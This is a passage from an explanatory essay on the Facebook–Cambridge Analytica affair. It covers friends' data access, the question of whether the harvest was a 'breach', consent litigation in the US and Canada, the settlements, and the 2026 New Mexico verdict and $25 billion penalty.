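More broadly, Facebook objected that Six4Three had "cherrypicked" the papers to support its case. It also distinguished friends' data from friends lists, which contain only names and profile pictures. Among the best-known companies in the papers, Netflix wrote in February 2015 that it would get "all friends, not just connected friends", and Lyft received access to mutual friends. Neither email shows that the company could read friends' likes or photos. The figure of 5,200 whitelisted apps comes from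 a November 2013 email, written before the change, so it is not a count of the apps that kept friends' data after 2015.

The distinction does not answer the Department of Justice's allegations, however, because the whitelisted developers in those allegations could read much more than names and pictures. Facebook's description of the extensions as "short term" also does not fit access that lasted until 2018.

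The privacy and commercial explanations are compatible. Facebook cited privacy in an internal document from August 2013 that was not written for the public, so its concern for users was probably not just public relations. But Zuckerberg had already proposed a central part of the change for commercial reasons. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook also assessed whether the affected apps bought advertising, brought in revenue or offered data in return while it was preparing Graph API v2. Privacy may explain why Facebook closed general access, but it cannot explain why the company considered an app's commercial value.

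### The limits of spring 2018

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook restricted developers again. In late March 2018 it began to require review before an app could request even the shortened friends list, as the developer Freitag noted in *Facebook API Now Requires Review for user_friends Permission*. According to a summary by Facebook (2018), developers also needed approval to access a user's likes, photos and posts, and for some permissions they had to verify their business and sign a contract.

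Facebook removed several permissions, including those for a user's religious and political views, relationships, education and work history. An app's access to a person's data now expired after 90 days unless the person renewed the permission or Facebook could confirm that the person was still using the app. The FTC later found that Facebook still gave selected companies access to user data through private "Partner APIs", approving each company separately.

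## Was it a breach or the platform working as designed?

On March 17, 2018, the day the first newspaper reports appeared, Facebook's deputy general counsel, Paul Grewal, wrote that it was "completely false" to call the harvest a data breach. He argued that people had chosen to sign up for Kogan's app and that nobody had broken into Facebook's systems or stolen passwords. Four days later, Zuckerberg called the affair "a breach of trust" between Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Facebook, and also between Facebook and its users.

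The two statements are compatible, because "breach" can stand for at least four different claims:

- Someone defeated a security control.
- A developer broke the Platform Policies by passing data on.
- Facebook deceived users about how far they controlled their data.
- Facebook betrayed its users' trust.

### Nobody broke in

Facebook was right that nobody defeated a security control. Kogan's app sent ordinary requests with valid access tokens, and Facebook's servers returned the data the permissions covered.

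Security often has a wider meaning in data protection law that includes how carefully a company controls the access it grants, so a company can fail to secure data by handing it to developers it has not checked. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum under the law that applied. It found that Facebook had let developers use people's information without clear enough consent and had not done enough to protect it. Facebook dropped its appeal a year later without admitting liability.

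Many critics thought the lack of a break-in made matters worse, because it meant any developer could have done the same. Ian Bogost, a game designer and academic, argued this from experience in a March 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, *My Cow Game Extracted Your Facebook Data*. In 2010 he had released Cow Clicker, a parody of Facebook games. Players clicked on a picture of a cow, then waited hours to click again. He wrote that even this parody had given him enough data to profile its players, and that the data was still on his server.

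Bogost's example mainly concerns the players' own data. But the access Kogan used was also common, since 13,000 apps requested friends' data every day. Few of those apps are known to have sold what they collected.

### Did Kogan break the rules?

Facebook said that Kogan had misused a legitimate service by presenting his app as academic research and then, in violation of the Platform Policies, passing the data to a political consultancy. The contract between GSR and SCL largely confirms the claim about passing on the data, because it licensed Facebook data to a paying client, which the policies did not allow.

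The collection itself probably broke the rules as well. Apps were supposed to request only data they had a use for, and a personality survey did not need the likes of the participant's friends. The critics' claim that Facebook permitted the harvest is therefore truer of its software than of its written rules.

Canada's privacy commissioner reported in 2019 that Kogan's app had applied in May 2014 for extended permissions under Graph API v2. Facebook refused because the app would not use the data to improve its users' experience. A reviewer had therefore identified the problem before the first of the four paid survey waves, but Facebook only refused the new permissions. The app kept its old ones for another year, during which it carried out the harvest.

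Kogan told the BBC in March 2018 that Facebook and Cambridge Analytica were using him as a scapegoat. He said he had believed that he was acting properly and that many other developers used data in similar ways. His app's terms of service had openly claimed the right to sell and license the data, and Facebook had not objected. He told British MPs that no one could break Facebook's policy because it did not exist in practice.

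Kogan could also point to how Facebook treated Joseph Chancellor, his partner in GSR. Facebook hired Chancellor as a researcher in November 2015, about a month before it told Kogan to delete the data, and still employed Chancellor when the scandal broke.

These points help explain why Kogan might have expected no trouble, but they do not clear him. His terms of service could not override the Facebook rules he had accepted, and his participants' friends had never seen those terms. He also shared responsibility for the false assurance that the app would not take participants' identities. His complaint is stronger as an objection to selective blame, because he broke a rule that Facebook had done little to enforce and then became the public face of a much wider practice.

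### Uneven enforcement

Sandy Parakilas, who worked on developer compliance at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, said in 2018 that he could not remember the company auditing any developer's stored data. Facebook's main remedies were to ask questions, threaten legal action or cut off access.

The Department of Justice alleged that penalties depended partly on a developer's financial value to Facebook, which suggests that the problem was more than a lack of staff. The allegation fits with Facebook's plans to consider apps' advertising spending when deciding who would keep access. But it never went to trial, and it does not show how many developers escaped punishment for this reason.

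The speed of Facebook's responses also varied. It agreed to cut off Vine, a competitor's app, on the day the app launched. But although it concluded in December 2015 that Kogan's transfer to Cambridge Analytica had broken its rules, it did not suspend Kogan or the firm from its platform until March 16, 2018, the day before the newspapers published. Facebook probably relied on their assurances and had little reason to look further until the press did. There is no good evidence that it spared them for money.

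After the scandal broke, Zuckerberg promised to investigate all apps that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 change, and to tell people whose data an app had misused. By September 2019, Facebook had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers. It said many of the apps had never been released or had developers who didn't answer its questions, so the number of suspensions doesn't measure how many apps misused data.

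An internal report on this investigation became public through litigation about five years after the scandal. According to *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026), the report showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had access to user data. Kint, who heads a trade association of online publishers and has long criticised Facebook, presents this as a measure of the risk, but the finding does not establish what those developers did with the data.

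### What users had agreed to

Facebook's best answer to the charge of deception is that it had disclosed the practice. It told users in its data policy that people they shared information with could pass it on to apps, and explained how to limit this. Anyone who read the policy and found the settings could have refused friend permissions.

A US federal judge, Vince Chhabria, considered this defence in September 2019, when Facebook asked him to dismiss a consumer class action in California. Facebook argued partly that people give up their privacy in anything they share with friends. Chhabria rejected this, holding that a person who shares something with a limited audience can still have a right to keep it from others.

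Facebook did better on consent. California contract law generally holds people to terms they accepted, whether or not they read them. Chhabria concluded that users who joined after roughly 2009, when Facebook's terms began to describe the practice, had agreed to let friends' apps obtain their information. But he let claims proceed for people who joined earlier. He also found that the terms did not adequately disclose that whitelisted developers kept their access or that Facebook shared information with business partners such as device makers.

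Chhabria was ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue, so he assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. The ruling still shows how much depends on the legal question, because a sentence in a long policy may be enough to form a contract even if the company's other statements mislead people. Someone who chose "Friends" for a photo had good reason to think that the setting determined who received it.

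Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) generally requires companies to get meaningful consent, not just agreement to a contract, before they disclose personal information. The country's privacy commissioner took Facebook to court over the sharing, including its effect on app users' friends. According to CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic that intervened in the case, only 272 Canadians installed Kogan's app, but Facebook estimated that it might have disclosed data about more than 600,000.

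Facebook initially won in 2023, when the Federal Court dismissed the case because the commissioner had not proved it, as Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA* explains. The commissioner had not used his power to compel evidence from Facebook and had offered no expert evidence on what the company could have done differently, which left what the judge called an "evidentiary vacuum".

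In September 2024, the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the lower court's decision in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc.*, in a judgment by Rennie (2024). The judges held that the test was objective, so the lower court should not have relied so heavily on the lack of expert evidence and user testimony. They also said it had "failed to inquire" into friends' consent separately from app installers' consent, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Facebook did not adequately protect user data in Cambridge Analytica scandal*.

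App users at least saw a permission screen, but their friends could rely only on Facebook's general terms, about 4,500 words long, and its data policy, about 9,100 words long. The appeal court found that the friends had no real opportunity to consent. It also found that Facebook had failed to safeguard users' data before disclosing it, as Wall reports in *Federal Court of Appeal overturns Federal Court decision*.

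Facebook appealed again, this time to the Supreme Court of Canada. The court heard the case on March 19, 2026 and reserved judgment, according to the docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* (Swift, 2026) reports that the justices repeatedly pressed Facebook's lawyer on whether its policies had allowed meaningful consent. The docket listed no judgment as of July, and an October 26 post on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026) suggests the case was still pending then.

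### The breach of trust

Zuckerberg conceded in his first public response that Facebook had betrayed its users' trust, and no court is needed to decide that question. Although his concession can be read narrowly, as regret that Facebook had trusted Kogan, Facebook had also known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had received data from the app. It did not begin notifying the affected people until April 2018, so for more than two years they could not complain, change their settings in response or ask anyone to delete the data.

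A person can reasonably feel betrayed by Facebook's later silence even if its terms had disclosed friend permissions, because the terms described what apps might collect and Facebook stayed silent about something it knew had happened.

### What the settlements left undecided

In the United States, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, settled most of the large cases before a court could rule on the facts. Kint gives the amounts:

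| Case | Amount | Main allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | Facebook violated the 2012 Order, partly by misleading users about their control over data shared with friends | New privacy duties, but no trial |
| SEC, 2019 | $100 million | Facebook described misuse of data to investors as a mere possibility when it knew of a case | No trial |
| Consumer class action, 2022 | $725 million | Facebook shared users' data with outsiders without valid consent | Payments to users, but no trial |
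| 46 states and two territories, 2026 | $459 million | Facebook violated state laws in connection with Cambridge Analytica | States gave up their claims |

Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the FTC and SEC cases. The FTC's $5 billion penalty was for allegedly breaking an existing order, and its case also covered other practices, such as using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising. The amount was therefore not a penalty for the Cambridge Analytica harvest alone. The SEC's case was about misleading statements to investors, and would have concerned the same statements even if every user had consented to the sharing.

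The class action came closest to testing whether users had consented, but Chhabria's 2019 ruling only decided which claims could continue. In February 2023, after the parties announced the settlement, he sanctioned Facebook and its lawyers for obstructing the plaintiffs' search for evidence.

The states' agreement was part of a much larger settlement over harm to children, announced in August 2026. In return for $459 million, the participating states released Meta from claims related to Cambridge Analytica, including claims based on facts they did not yet know. Those states are therefore less likely to test the remaining questions in court.

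In a Delaware suit, shareholders accused Facebook's directors of overpaying the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The parties settled for $190 million in July 2025, after the first day of trial. A separate shareholder suit in California was continuing in August 2026, according to Kint. An appeals court revived the District of Columbia attorney general's lawsuit in 2025.

A company may settle to avoid cost, publicity or the risk of a larger loss, and the other side may settle because its case is uncertain. The payments show that leaving these claims unresolved was expensive, but they do not establish whether Facebook deceived anyone.

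### The New Mexico trial

New Mexico refused to join the other states and took its case to a jury in Santa Fe in September 2026. It had sued under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids false or misleading statements that may deceive consumers. ABC News' *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* (2026) reported the state's estimate that the harvest had exposed about 350,000 residents, out of more than 1.3 million Facebook users there. But the state asked jurors to consider what Facebook had told everyone in New Mexico, so the case covered far more people than those whose data Kogan collected.

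On September 25, the jury found that Facebook had wilfully deceived the public in 26 statements. The statements dated from 2010 to 2021 and covered data practices as well as misinformation, hate speech and the equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that some concerned the investigation of outside apps that Facebook had begun in 2018. *Meet the New Mexico Judge Who Just Ordered META to Pay* (Valdes-Rodriguez, 2026), a blog post that strongly supports the ruling, reported that the jury did not find wilful deception in all 29 statements it considered and also rejected a claim about how Facebook took down harmful posts.

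The jury counted 43,899,720 deceptive practices by multiplying statements by their expected audiences, so the total doesn't measure how many people were harmed or how many profiles were taken. The average is about 1.7 million per statement, in a state with roughly 2.1 million people. The jury also found five unconscionable practices.

On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 for each deceptive practice. The maximum of $5,000 each would have come to about $219.5 billion. The penalty is more than 50 times what the 46 states and two territories together accepted for their Cambridge Analytica claims, though the New Mexico verdict covered more subjects.

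Mathew wrote in his judgment, as quoted by Valdes-Rodriguez, that Facebook had promised users that they controlled their data, and that "This was false." *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that he also found Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. The order quotes a private email in which Zuckerberg discussed giving people a chance to adjust their privacy settings during a change to those settings, "but obviously don't encourage it."

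Meta's lawyers told the jury that the company had investigated suspicious apps and greatly improved its safeguards. According to ABC News, they also argued that the state had found just two breaches despite having five years to investigate, and that the jurors had heard of only one Cambridge Analytica.

This argument has some force, because critics often speak as if many developers had secretly sold data on the same scale, and few such cases are known. But the small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse was rare, because the public depended largely on Facebook to reveal them. According to Hendricks, the judge found that Facebook had promised to tell people when apps misused their data but had notified users about only two apps out of thousands. Apps tied to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans.

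Meta also argued that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. Under the Unfair Practices Act, a statement can be unlawful because it tends to deceive, so the state does not always have to prove that a particular person believed it. The objection may be stronger against the size of the penalty. Meta had asked the judge to impose no more than $3.45 billion and argued that a massive fine would violate the limits on excessive fines in the state and US constitutions.

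Meta told ABC News it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech", an objection mainly to the parts about content moderation. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected an appeal to take three or four years, during which the penalty would grow by 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day.

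The state also wants an injunction that would, among other things, place Meta under an independent monitor. As of late October 2026, Mathew had postponed that decision until both sides submitted further arguments.
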